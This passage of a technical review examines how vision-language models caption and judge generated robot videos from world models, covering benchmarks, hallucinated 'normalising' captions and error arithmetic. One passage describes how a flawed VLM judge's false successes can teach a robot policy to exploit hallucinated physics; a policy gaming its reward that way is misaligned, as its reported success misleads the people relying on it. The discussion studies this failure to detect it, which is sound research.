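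The untrained model correctly described the outcome in 15 of the 41 videos of unexpected but possible events, and it gave the wrong verdict on only one of those 15. Most of its errors on the 41 videos were already present in the description, which reported the event that usually happens instead of the one shown.

The written answers don't show whether the model missed an event or detected it and left it out. In four cases, the untrained model called an impossible video invalid without describing the problem. It may have detected something that it didn't write down, or it may have guessed. After training, 22 of the 56 correct verdicts lacked a description of the problem. Training also improved the descriptions, but less than the verdicts.

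Invented causes are easiest to find when the question asks for an explanation. One video in VideoHallu shows a watermelon bursting when shot and then becoming whole again. Models' explanations for such footage included that the bullet had missed or that the gun was a toy. In another case, a model trained to reason step by step described a falling feather and rock as a classic demonstration of Galileo's principle, although the video showed something else.

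Li and colleagues asked 20 models 2,433 questions of this kind, and the best model answered 51.4% correctly. Experts wrote the questions to target abnormal events that models have trouble detecting, so the score isn't an estimate of how often models fail on generated video in general. Step-by-step reasoning had little effect. It lowered Video-R1's accuracy from 50.8% to 48.3% and raised VideoChat-R1's from 44.2% to 45.3%. With or without it, both scored lower than the model they were built from, which answered 51.0% correctly.

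A model can also give the correct verdict but describe the video wrongly. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compiled 150 real videos and 150 implausible ones generated from the same first frames. It asked models whether the events follow physics and why, and people judged whether each answer described the video correctly. GPT-4o's answers were correct for 33% of the implausible videos and 85% of the real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct for 41% and 100%.

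They also trained an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, with an added component that follows small patches of the image through time. It recognized 84% of the implausible videos when it only had to label videos as plausible or implausible, but its explanation was right for 53%. With ordinary training and no added component, the figures were 83% and 34%. Both versions also labeled about half of the real videos implausible. A captioner like this would alert a reader that something is wrong but would often blame the wrong object, so it would be little help in finding out what the decoder lost.

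### Where newer models stand

Some of the disagreement between published results comes from test questions that can be answered without watching the video. Impossible Videos has a multiple-choice test in which one option describes a plausible event and four describe implausible ones. Motamed and colleagues gave GPT-4o the physics questions without the videos, and it answered 51.2% correctly, where guessing gives 20%. For their own test, they had people rewrite the options until the questions were hard to answer without the video. GPT-4o then scored about 22% without video, where guessing gives 14%. A high score on the Impossible Videos physics questions is therefore weak evidence of visual ability. The experiment with the three prompts used yes-or-no questions, so this flaw doesn't affect it.

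Cudlenco and colleagues tested three stronger models on 94 videos that their human raters unanimously judged valid or invalid. A video counted as invalid if people or objects appeared, disappeared or transformed without a plausible explanation. GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were right 55% to 56% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was right 58.5% of the time. Calling every video invalid would have been right 52% of the time.

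These similar scores hide opposite errors. If the published precision and recall figures are averages over valid and invalid videos, only one set of counts fits each model:

| Model | Invalid videos recognized (of 49) | Valid videos accepted (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 39 |

Gemini and Claude tended to answer "valid", as the explanation based on real footage predicts, but GPT-5.2 Pro rejected nearly every video. About half of the 94 videos came from the game engine, so their artificial look may have contributed, but the published results don't show whether it did.

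The most recent models with results are GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested on real and generated videos. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ratings of physical plausibility, from 1 to 5, and the reference ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in order. The table also gives the average overlap between the interval in which the model placed a violation and the interval that people marked.

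| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one video | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Choose the more plausible of two | 51% | 54% | 38% | 57% |
| Locate a violation in time | 42% | 53% | 47% | 55% |
| Name the violated principles (F1) | 33% | 44% | 41% | 52% |

Both newer models are clearly better than their predecessors at rating videos and at locating and naming violations. Some of the improvement in rating could come from recognizing generated video, because every real video had a reference rating of 5. A model that gave every real video a 5 and every generated one a 3 would get a positive correlation with the reference ratings without detecting any violations.

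In the comparison task, models did best on pairs of one real and one generated video. They did much worse on pairs of generated videos with similar content, most of which were rated within two points of each other. When both videos were real, neither was more plausible, but models tended to pick one anyway. The scores of 54% and 57% therefore mix several kinds of error, and it would be wrong to read them as chance results. The pairs of generated videos are the most relevant to captioning rollouts, since all decoded rollouts are generated.

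Peng and colleagues also found that some models give one rating disproportionately often. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave the top rating to a large share of both real and generated videos, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended to give the lowest. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had accepted most of the videos in the GTASA test. The direction of a model's bias thus depends on the task as well as the model, and training on real footage can't be the only cause.

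The results suggest that current models are fairly good at detecting when an object turns into something else, and at identifying what is wrong when told that something is. They are much weaker when an object quietly disappears, when objects narrowly fail to make contact, or when both videos in a pair are generated. Better models have improved more on the first group of tasks than on the second, though the strongest models haven't been tested on all of them.

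### What verdicts show about free captions

Nearly all of these figures come from questions about physics, while a captioner is usually just asked to describe the frames. Asking whether a video is physically valid can change the answer because it suggests that the video may not be, much like the warnings in the experiment with the three prompts. Models will therefore probably mention impossible events less often in free captions than they detect them in tests.

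A caption can still be useful when the captioner's verdict is wrong. If a captioner writes that the cup rose while the gripper was beside it, a reader can draw the right conclusion even if the captioner would have called the video valid. Six of InternVL2.5's answers to the impossible videos combined a correct observation with a wrong verdict. For captions, the share of correct observations is therefore more informative than the share of correct verdicts. The untrained model made correct observations on 7% of impossible events and 37% of unexpected ones. However, it was answering a question about validity or a named event, and it is a fairly small open model.

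The most direct evidence on free captions is a remark by Cudlenco and colleagues that the three models, when asked to describe invalid videos, tended to leave out the inconsistencies and describe the content as coherent. They give no count and don't break the result down by model, so it's unclear how far this applies to GPT-5.2 Pro, which rejected 48 of the 49 invalid videos when asked for a verdict. If it also described those videos as normal, it may have detected the problems and left them out. But it also rejected 40 of the 45 valid videos, so it may not have detected any specific problems.

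To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to have a model freely caption videos with known violations, then ask it a neutral question about the same moment, and repeat both steps on matched normal videos as a control. The NOAH test scored free captions, but its unexpected clips showed ordinary events.

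## How decoder and captioner errors combine

The separate error rates of the decoder and captioner don't determine how often the whole chain errs. A captioner that works well on real video may fail on blurred decoded frames, and it may also accurately describe a frame that the decoder got wrong.

### Replacing one part at a time

An oracle condition with real video measures the captioner's own errors. To separate the remaining errors by source, researchers can also caption the same video after encoding and decoding it. In an invented example, a captioner correctly describes 90% of real videos, 80% of the encoded and decoded ones, and 65% of decoded rollouts. The captioner then accounts for 10 points of error, and encoding and decoding for another 10. The last 15 come from wrong predictions or from the decoder's difficulty with predicted states. These amounts hold only for that captioner,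 because one that already fails on real video has less accuracy to lose when the frames get worse. The method also needs a real recording for every rollout, so it can't cover candidate plans that the robot never carries out.

*GroundedDream* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a world model, uses a video classifier to judge whether imagined attempts succeeded. The researchers first tested the classifier on simulator videos with known outcomes, where it missed 8 of 276 successes and accepted 24 of 224 failures. On that mix of videos, it would overstate the success rate by 3.2 percentage points even if every imagined frame were perfect.

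*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the frames by comparing predicted video with real recordings of the same movements. About 40% of the attempts in its human-operated recordings failed, so a world model that always shows success does badly. In the paper's example, a real gripper misses a piece of fruit while the predicted video shows a successful grasp. A VLM scores the outcomes against criteria such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", so its mistakes can count against the world model. Duan and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing tasks whose outcomes are easy to see.

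### The FOREWARN experiment

Wu, Tian and colleagues ran FOREWARN's two oracle conditions on the cup task and on a second task, in which the robot picks up a bag of chips by its edge or middle. One condition tested an image captioner, and the other a model that reads latent states directly.

GPT-4o received 16 of the images in time order, with views from outside and from the robot's wrist, and had to describe the robot's behaviour in one sentence. Its instructions were to attend to the grasp, name the part of the object the robot held, and not invent a contact position. GPT-4o had no training on these tasks.

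The latent reader was Llama 3.2, an open VLM with 11 billion parameters, with its image encoder removed. A single added layer fed the world model's latent states, reduced from 64 to 16, into the language model. Wu, Tian and colleagues trained this reader on robot recordings paired with correct narrations they wrote by hand. They also trained an ordinary Llama 3.2 to narrate the outcome from the current image and the planned actions, without a world model.

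The table shows how often a narration matched the real behaviour, in the judgement of a human labeller.

| Reader and input | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, real frames | 61% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, decoded frames | 36% | 33% | 35% |
| Latent reader, true future | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| Latent reader, predicted future | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Llama, current image and actions | 37% | 36% | 37% |

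GPT-4o lost 17 points on average when decoded frames replaced real ones (25 for the cup and 10 for the bag). The latent reader lost 3 points on average when predicted states replaced true ones (5 for the cup and 2 for the bag). There are good reasons to doubt that the same wrong prediction lowers both readers' scores equally, so GPT-4o's 17-point loss may not split into 3 points from prediction and 14 from the decoder.

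The main one is that the latent reader was trained on predicted latent states but had to produce narrations of the real recordings. Suppose the world model often predicted a firm hold in situations where the real cup slipped. The reader could learn to write "the cup slips" for those states, a correction GPT-4o had no chance to learn. The reader's narrations would then match reality better than the prediction did, and the 3-point loss would understate the prediction errors.

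GPT-4o's score on decoded frames may also be close to chance. The cup narrations describe a handle grasp, a rim grasp or a failed grasp. If these outcomes were equally common, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and GPT-4o was right 36% of the time. The decoded frames may therefore have given it almost no usable information about the grasp. A captioner that was right 90% of the time on real frames could then lose far more than 17 points on decoded ones. The world model's frames were only 64 by 64 pixels, so if the real frames were larger, some of the loss comes from resolution alone.

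The number of test rollouts is also unclear, since the caption of the results table gives 50 and the text gives 30 per task. If each condition had used separate rollouts, the 17-point loss would have a standard error of about 7 points with 50 per task and 9 with 30. The 3-point loss would have a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so it is compatible with no loss or with a loss of 10 points. Using the same rollouts in both conditions would probably make the comparisons more precise. The paper's error margins account for variation across repeated queries and training runs, but not for the choice of rollouts.

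The two losses are nearly equal on the paper's other measure, in which GPT-4o rated how similar each narration was to the correct one, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's own narrations fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with decoded frames, and the latent reader's fell from 0.81 to 0.76 with predicted states. The human judgement is the better measure, because two sentences about different grasps share most of their words and can get a fairly high similarity rating. Still, the gap between decoded frames and latent states is not a firm finding, because it barely shows on one of the measures.

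Net losses also conceal changes in both directions. *LookStep* (2026), a paper on navigation agents that predict future states, gives a useful bound:

error with predicted future ≤ error with true future + share of cases in which the answer changes

GPT-4o's error rate was 65% on decoded frames and 48% on real ones, so at least 17% of its narrations must have changed in meaning. The true share could be much higher. For example, if GPT-4o was right on the decoded frames but wrong on the real ones in 10% of cases, then the reverse happened in 27%, and at least 37% of narrations changed. Publishing the results for each rollout would show how often each case occurred.

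The result that GPT-4o was wrong about half the time on real frames still holds. In one example with the bag, it reported a grasp at the edge from both real and decoded frames, although the robot had gripped the middle, so better frames would not have fixed that narration. The latent reader's much higher accuracy shows that training for this task helps, but the reader only had to distinguish a handful of outcomes described in hand-written labels. Its score is weak evidence of how it would describe an event outside those labels, such as the cup vanishing.

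Newer VLMs would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. Four newer models classified how and why robot policies succeeded or failed, using 200 recordings for each of three policies. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest average accuracy, 51.6%, and Gemini 3.1 had the best result for any single policy, 63.1%. When the gripper hadn't touched anything, Gemini 3.1 reported contact and an attempted grasp more than half the time. The answer categories differ from those in the FOREWARN test, so these percentages don't measure progress since GPT-4o.

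The loss from using predicted latent states may not stay small in other settings either. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the latent outcome of each of 12 candidate motions and picks the motion whose predicted outcome is closest to the instruction. In one version, replacing the predictions with the true future states raised success from 92% to 94% on the training tasks and from 76% to 88% on test tasks with new images, wording and cube colours. Prediction errors lowered success by six times as many percentage points on the test tasks, even though the robot's 12 motions were the same.

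### Why multiplying two accuracies misleads

If a decoder's frames are right 80% of the time and a captioner is right 90% of the time, it seems natural to expect correct narrations 72% of the time. The full formula has another term:

P(narration right) = P(frames right) × P(text right, given right frames) + P(frames wrong) × P(text right, given wrong frames)

"Right" here means matching the real outcome, which is how Wu, Tian and colleagues scored narrations. Multiplying the two accuracies leaves out the second half of the formula. It also usually relies on the captioner's accuracy on real video, which may be higher than its accuracy on decoded frames, even when those frames show the right event.

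Dividing FOREWARN's 35% by its 52% gives 67%. This is the share of rollouts with correct frames only if GPT-4o never wrote a correct narration for wrong frames and was as accurate on correct decoded frames as on real ones. If it wrote correct narrations for 20% of the rollouts with wrong frames, the share falls to 47%.

In a separate test of FOREWARN's parts, the world model's predictions were 78% accurate. If 78% of the decoded rollouts also showed the right outcome, GPT-4o was right about at most 45% of those, since that would already account for its 35% accuracy across all decoded rollouts (0.78 × 0.45 ≈ 0.35). So GPT-4o probably had more trouble with correct decoded frames than with real ones, although that test used other rollouts and the paper doesn't explain how it scored the predictions.

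Two hypothetical cases show what the product leaves out. In both, 80 of 100 rollouts have correct frames, with 50 showing successful lifts of the cup and 30 showing misses. The captioner correctly describes 90% of the lifts and 90% of the misses, which gives 72 correct narrations.

In the repair case, the cup vanishes from the gripper halfway up in the other 20 decoded rollouts, although the real robot lifts it every time. The captioner fills in the expected outcome, writing "the robot lifts the cup" for 19 of the 20 and mentioning the vanishing cup once. Those 19 captions are true of the real robot. With the 72 correct captions from the first 80 rollouts, they bring the total to 91 of 100, whereas multiplying the decoder and captioner accuracies predicts only 72.

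In the false-report case, the real robot misses the cup in those 20 rollouts, but the frames show the cup rising beside the gripper with nothing holding it. The captioner again writes "the robot lifts the cup" for 19 of them and mentions the fault in the other. All 19 of those captions are false, and 72 of the 100 narrations are correct overall.

The table adds a variation on the false-report case in which the captioner describes the floating cup every time.

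| Case | Correct narrations | Faulty rollouts with a warning | "Lifts the cup" narrations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 91 | 1 of 20 | 64 of 67 |
| False report | 72 | 1 of 20 | 45 of 67 |
| Same frames, fault described | 72 | 20 of 20 | 45 of 48 |

The repair and false-report cases produce the same text, with 67 lifts, 32 misses and one fault, so a reader can't tell whether the lifts are 96% or 67% reliable. Someone watching the frames would at least notice 20 strange videos in either case.

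In the false-report case, multiplication happens to give the right number of correct narrations, but that number doesn't show the most important change: the normalising captions have removed the warning. Captions that described the fault wouldn't predict any more outcomes correctly, since "the cup floats up" isn't what happens either. But they would raise the reliability of the remaining "lifts" captions from 67% to 94%, because the reader could set the 20 faulty rollouts aside. An accuracy score that counts a described fault and a confident false report as equal errors doesn't reflect this improvement.

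Sometimes the frames contain no sign that anything is wrong. *EVO-WAM* (2026) concerns world action models, which predict future frames and the robot's actions together. In one generated video, a blue stapler reaches a scale. When a simulator executes the actions generated with that video, the stapler stays on the table. In a sample of 700 generated rollouts, a check that relied on votes by a VLM accepted 63 of the roughly 490 whose actions failed. Those 63 made up about a third of all the rollouts it accepted. The figures don't show how often the VLM misread the video and how often it correctly described a success that the actions couldn't produce.

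FOREWARN also provides a real case in which multiplication goes badly wrong. Wu, Tian and colleagues tested it as a failure monitor, which had to decide whether a planned action would satisfy the instruction. They measured the accuracy of each part and of the whole:

| | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's prediction | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| Narration | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Reasoning about the narration | 100% | 85% | 93% |
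| Product of the three | 72% | 45% | 58% |
| Whole system | 90% | 75% | 83% |

For the cup, the whole system was more accurate than its world model. If all the tests used the same 20 trajectories, at least two correct verdicts followed from wrong predictions. This can happen because the verdict is only success or failure. For a guest's cup of water, a rim grasp and a failed grasp are both failures, so confusing them doesn't change the verdict. Training may also have taught the latent reader to correct some of the world model's mistakes. The version of Llama without a world model had an even larger gap between narration and verdict accuracy, with correct narrations in 35% of cases and correct verdicts in 63%.

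Wu, Tian and colleagues blame the world model's imprecise predictions for most of the system's failures. Their numbers support this only weakly. The predictions were only slightly less accurate than the narrations, and more accurate for the bag. When the latent reader received the true future in the main experiment, 15% of its narrations were still wrong.

### What the robot did with the narrations

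FOREWARN's language model narrates six candidate plans, then picks the narration that best fits the instruction. To test whether the narrations help the robot choose, Wu, Tian and colleagues compared FOREWARN with systems that skip parts of this process. They used the cup and bag tasks and a third task, placing a fork in a bowl. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, in the order cup, bag, fork.

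| System | Instruction from training | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% / 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% / 60% |
| Success classifier on latent states | 80% / 70% / 70% | 0% / 10% / 20% |
| Latent reader that picks plans without narrating | 80% / 40% / 50% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| Llama that narrates without a world model | 40% / 20% / 20% | 30% / 50% / 20% |

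On instructions seen in training, a simple classifier did as well as FOREWARN, so the text added nothing there. The new instructions reversed some of the preferences, such as making the rim of a cup the right place to grip when the handle had oil on it. The classifier kept choosing by the old preferences and did worse than the policy alone. FOREWARN could apply the new instructions to the same kind of narration, which is the paper's best evidence for turning predictions into text before choosing among them.

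The experiment didn't test steering a robot by GPT-4o's captions of decoded frames. This would probably have failed, because the captions were about as accurate as the narrations Llama produced without a world model, and steering by those narrations improved little on the policy. Yuan and colleagues later got captions of decoded frames to work, but they used a newer captioner and asked it to make coarser distinctions, such as which bin held the cup.

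Reading latent states was also fast. For six plans, prediction took 0.1 seconds, narration took 1.3 seconds and choosing a plan took 2.3 seconds. Llama without a world model took 19.7 seconds for narration alone, partly because it processed every image patch as a separate token, while the latent reader used one token per predicted state.

### Agents that act on generated futures

FOREWARN narrates every candidate, but other agents decide when to ask for a predicted future and what to do with it, which creates further opportunities for error. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs on four interactive tasks, including puzzles, navigation and robot manipulation. Before acting, an agent could try an action in a copy of the environment. The copy behaved exactly like the original, so the predicted states were always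 correct (an oracle condition for the world model), and any harm had to come from how the agents used them.

Average success fell for six of the nine models when they had access to the copy. GPT-4o dropped from 40% to 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one and two points, and one small Qwen model stayed the same. On robot manipulation, seven of the nine did worse. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. They estimate that agents misused predicted rollouts about 15% of the time, for instance by misinterpreting them or planning repeatedly without making progress.

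Part of the decline may come from the step limit rather than from misreading. In the published procedure, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent that interprets every rollout correctly can still run out of steps. The agents that simulated most often were also the least successful, but they may have faced the hardest problems.

In a second set of tests, the VLMs answered questions about images and could ask a video generator, Wan2.1, to show what would happen. Average accuracy changed by no more than one point, but this is weak evidence about the value of the videos because most models hardly ever used the generator and GPT-5 never did. Qian and colleagues noticed a way for errors to reinforce each other. An agent with a wrong hypothesis often asks the generator to show it, and the generator produces a plausible video that the agent then treats as confirmation.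 A captioner that describes a rollout generated from motor commands doesn't have this problem, because the captioner's guesses aren't part of the request for the video.

Simulation helped more reliably in *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Its agents always propose several plans, generate a video or image of each outcome, and choose the best plan. The generated views raised a VLM agent's success at recognizing partly hidden objects from 50.3% to as much as 64.8%, and at navigating to the place shown in a picture from 35.4% to 46.5%. For robot manipulation, the best result was 46.5%, compared with 44.5% without a world model, a difference of four attempts in 200.

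A weaker manipulation policy gained much more from the same generator, rising from 24.0% to 44.7%. This suggests that generated futures can help with manipulation, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the frames from the benefit of having another model choose among plans. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger agent's small gain to the difficulty of predicting contact and precise motion.

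Their results also suggest that accuracy makes frames useful. On the recognition task, generators whose predictions closely matched the true views led to more success, while attractive images did not guarantee it. Generators that weren't trained on the agent's actions sometimes ignored the intended movement and showed something typical of web video instead.

### Training a model to reject misleading rollouts

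Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Meet Language Models*, trained a VLM to decide when to trust a generated video. The model receives one image and a multiple-choice question about what will happen next. It decides whether to request a video. If it does, it writes the request and labels the result "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". After up to three attempts, it outputs how far it will rely on the videos, followed by its answer.

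The training method, PF-OPSD, uses a second model that has access to the true future video and the correct answer. This evaluator tries out alternatives to the decisions of the model in training and scores each one:

score = 1 if the answer is correct − 0.05 per video − 0.5 for accepting a misleading video − 0.25 for rejecting a useful one

The penalty for trusting a bad video is therefore twice the penalty for ignoring a good one. The model being trained learns to favour higher-scoring decisions but never receives the true future itself.

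Giving an untrained model access to the generator didn't help. Without videos, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 correctly answered 33.2% of puzzle questions and 39.8% of questions about real scenes, and its scores were about one point lower with them. Training on worked examples of the whole procedure raised these scores to 61.8% and 59.6%, and PF-OPSD raised them further to 72.3% and 70.4%. Removing the step in which the model judges the video lowered the scores to 65.3% and 64.8%. Forcing the model to request a video for every question lowered them less, to 68.6% and 67.2%, which suggests that judging the videos matters more than deciding when to ask for them.

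Zhou and colleagues then gave the trained model videos of known quality. It accepted 92.3% of the good ones, 15.7% of those that left out the decisive interaction, 13.8% of those with physical inconsistencies and 9.0% of the corrupted ones. Its answers were correct 88.7% of the time with good videos and 63% to 65% with each kind of bad one. In the main tests, it was right about 67% of the time when it didn't request a video. Bad videos seem to have done limited damage, though this compares results on different sets of questions.

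The acceptance rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's precision and recall figures, which compare the model's decisions with the evaluator's labels of which videos were useful. Taken literally, these figures imply that the evaluator labelled about 95 of the 100 corrupted videos useful and that the model rejected most of them. Either the table contains a mistake, or the model learned to reject videos that look damaged even when they point to the right answer. The labels come from another VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, so they may contain some of the errors that the training is meant to prevent.

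A more direct test paired misleading videos with 120 questions that the model could answer correctly by reasoning alone. The model rejected 78.3% of the videos and followed 12.5%. Its final answers were right 81.7% of the time, so it got nearly a fifth of the questions wrong despite being able to answer them by reasoning alone. On 150 other questions, where its reasoning alone was wrong but the video was correct, it followed the video 82.7% of the time, so it wasn't simply ignoring videos that disagreed with its reasoning.

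## Checks on generated frames and their captions

A normalising caption looks just like an accurate one, so reading the caption is not enough to detect it. Researchers have tried changing the VLM's instructions, camera views, scoring scale and training. Other checks don't use the VLM and instead compare the frames with the robot's commands or with real camera images. Most of this work concerns VLMs as judges, which score a generated video, rather than as captioners, which describe it. The difference matters because a judge can sometimes safely ignore a fault that a captioner should report.

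### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest check is a warning in the prompt. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy inside a world model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a reward. As the judge, GPT-4o received every third frame of a rollout of up to 40 steps and gave a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The prompt included a warning that the video comes from a prediction model and "may contain some artifacts", but it didn't list the artefacts or specify whether the judge should overlook them or count them against the robot. A general warning of this kind can simply make a VLM reject more videos, as happened with InternVL when it was told that AI had generated the video.

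A false success can do a lot of harm in this system. The policy attempts each task eight times, and the training signal for an attempt is:

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If all eight attempts fail but the judge accepts one because of an artefact, that attempt gets a signal of +2.5 and each of the others gets −0.35. The policy then learns to repeat the actions that produced the artefact. The rewards must still have been right fairly often, because success on a real arm rose from 4% to 72% for putting a toy eggplant in a sink and from 8% to 78% for putting it in a basket. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without the warning, so its effect is unknown. They list VLM hallucination as a limitation and acknowledge that policies could exploit hallucinated physics.

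To evaluate policies inside the world model, a VLM judged each rollout five times, and the majority verdict was used. If each judgement had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the scene leads the VLM to the same mistake every time, voting doesn't help.

Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, give their judge much more specific instructions. Their world model generates a video for each of ten candidate movements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the videos to select one. It receives all 81 frames of each clip, at 15 frames per second. The prompt warns that the video may show the desired outcome even though the robot didn't cause it, and it describes three faults that rule out a success:

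- Contact without touch: the object moves while the gripper is only near it.
- Coasting after release: the object continues towards the goal after the gripper has stopped or moved away.
- Jumps: the goal state appears after a sudden break in the video.

Before giving a verdict, the judge chooses the cause of the movement from a list that includes a push, a grasp, teleportation and the object moving on its own. The verdict then depends partly on the chosen cause, which should make it harder to work backwards from a plausible final frame. This doesn't help if the VLM never detects the fault.

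Using this judge to choose among the videos improved success across several simulated tasks, and more candidates gave better results. This supports the system as a whole, but Alzayer and colleagues don't report how often the judge detects each fault. They report a correlation of 0.982 between policies' success rates in generated video and in the simulator, but according to the main text, people scored those videos by hand, so the correlation doesn't measure Gemini's accuracy.

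The strict rules can also reject correct behavior. The prompt states that objects in this environment have no momentum, so any progress after the gripper lets go counts as a fault. A robot that drops a cup into a bin releases the cup before it reaches the goal, so this judge would reject a good drop. Anyone who borrows the prompt has to adapt the no-momentum rule to the task.

### Forgiving a fault or reporting it

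*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach in one of its tests, which compares how often policies succeed in a world model and in a simulator. The judge receives five frames of a correct execution and five frames of the generated video, and mainly compares the two endings. The prompt lists "object deformation, color shifts" among the differences to tolerate.

Suppose the cup turns into a shapeless lump on its way to the left bin and is whole again when it gets there. Someone scoring the policy can reasonably overlook the lump, because the policy didn't cause it and the same movements may well put a real cup in the bin. But the lump is important to someone reading the robot's plan, because the world model or the decoder stopped representing the cup correctly halfway through, so the ending may be no more reliable than the middle.

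A lenient judge gives this rollout the same score as a flawless one, while a strict judge scores it the same as a rollout in which the robot misses the cup. A single verdict can't convey both the outcome and the fault, so a reader needs separate answers. *WorldArena* has a separate test of physical interaction, scored from 1 to 5, with the lowest score for rollouts in which objects pass through the robot, but its scores don't affect the verdict on the policy.

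A lenient judge may also be unsafe for scoring policies. Both world models in the policy test showed consistently higher success rates than the simulator. Shang and colleagues suggest that the models partly overfitted to successful examples, which is plausible, but the judge's leniency may also have contributed. Another limitation of their prompt for captioning is that it needs frames of a correct execution, which a robot considering a new plan does not have.

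### Different cameras for faults and progress

The world model in *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generates two fixed outside views and one view from the robot's wrist. Physical inconsistencies appear mostly in the wrist view, where the image changes quickly. The prompt therefore tells the judge to use the wrist view only to detect faults in the world model and to assess progress from the fixed views. One fault the prompt describes is a robot that is near an object in the fixed view while the object is missing from the wrist view. Checking for this kind of mismatch doesn't require real video of the outcome.

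The judge, GPT-4o, gives each rollout a score from 0 to 5.

| Score | What the rollout shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the object but doesn't finish, or a model fault occurs while it handles the object |
| 3 | A model fault occurs at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot approaches the object but doesn't touch it |
| 1 | A model fault occurs during the approach |
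| 0 | Anything else |

The scale credits a policy for the progress it makes before the world model fails. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes, the policy gets 4 points, whereas a yes-or-no judge would record a failure.

Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies through 4,186 rollouts and compared the policies' average scores with a ranking from real robots. The rank correlation was 0.970. It fell to 0.922 with yes-or-no scores and to 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist view to assess success. Both results favour using a graded scale and judging success without the wrist view, but they rest on few policies. With eight policies, one swap between neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by about 0.024, so the first drop equals roughly two swaps and the second four or five.

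A judge's average success rates can correlate highly with the true rates even if it mislabels many individual rollouts. Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. The judged success rates will be 41%, 55% and 69%, which correlate perfectly with the true rates, but about a third of the rollouts accepted for the weakest policy will be failures.

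The scale is also ambiguous, because a score of 4 can mean either that the robot nearly finished or that the world model broke down. The judge sees one frame per second, in two batches of 15, and the final score is the higher of the two batch scores. If an object vanishes in the first half and reappears at the goal in the second, the rollout can still get a 5.

UPS uses the cameras almost the other way round. Its prompt has the captioner judge the cup grasp from the rim in the wrist view, understandably, since the outside view may not show where the fingers are. But if wrist views are as unreliable in UPS as in RoboWorld, the captioner is getting the most important detail from the worse image. Asking about each view separately would at least show when they disagree.

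### Training a judge on human scores

Instead of writing better instructions, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, trained a VLM to reproduce human scores. People compared generated rollouts with real ones and gave each a score from 0 to 3:

- 3: the outcome matches the real one and the video looks right.
- 2: the outcome matches, but the video has visible flaws.
- 1: the outcome is wrong, but the video is stable.
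- 0: the outcome is wrong and the video falls apart.

The trained judge is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. It receives the task and 15 to 32 frames, sampled at two per second, each with three camera views. It outputs a score and written reasons, including separate assessments of video quality, instruction following, and physics. On more than 5,000 videos, its score matched the human score 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. The rank correlation was 0.76.

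Ma and colleagues call this near-perfect agreement, which is too strong. A score of 2 means the generated outcome was right and a score of 1 means it was wrong, so a judge that is off by one level can get the outcome backwards. These errors count as near misses in the 99.2% figure. The scores also seem bunched together. The published error and agreement figures imply a standard deviation of only about half a level, so a judge that always gave the most common score would probably match people's scores on at least half the videos.

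Rare faults are an even bigger problem for this kind of average. Suppose the cup vanishes in 50 of the 5,000 videos. The judge disagreed with people on about 12% of videos, or some 610, so it could have missed all 50 and still achieved the published result. Catching all 50 would have raised its agreement by at most one percentage point. A useful test for captioning would report, for each type of fault, how many faulty videos the judge caught and how many clean ones it wrongly rejected.

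The training also gives the written reasons little weight. Explanations contain far more words than scores, so Ma and colleagues gave the score a weight of 8 and let the weight of the explanatory text fall as low as 0.05. That makes sense for a judge, but a captioner is used for its text, and a judge trained this way could learn to give the right score while attributing the problem to the wrong object.

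Still, training seems better than relying on a general prompt about physics. Ma and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-VL, without further training, to rate contact, force and friction in videos from a public contest. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human outcome scores. It did much better when rating whether the scene looked properly three-dimensional (0.86) or whether the robot followed the instruction (0.84). A video can be physically plausible and show the wrong outcome, so even perfect physics ratings could have had a low correlation. But Ma and colleagues conclude that current VLMs can't judge physical realism reliably enough to rank similar world models, which fits the results on impossible videos.

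### A reliability score that doesn't use a captioner

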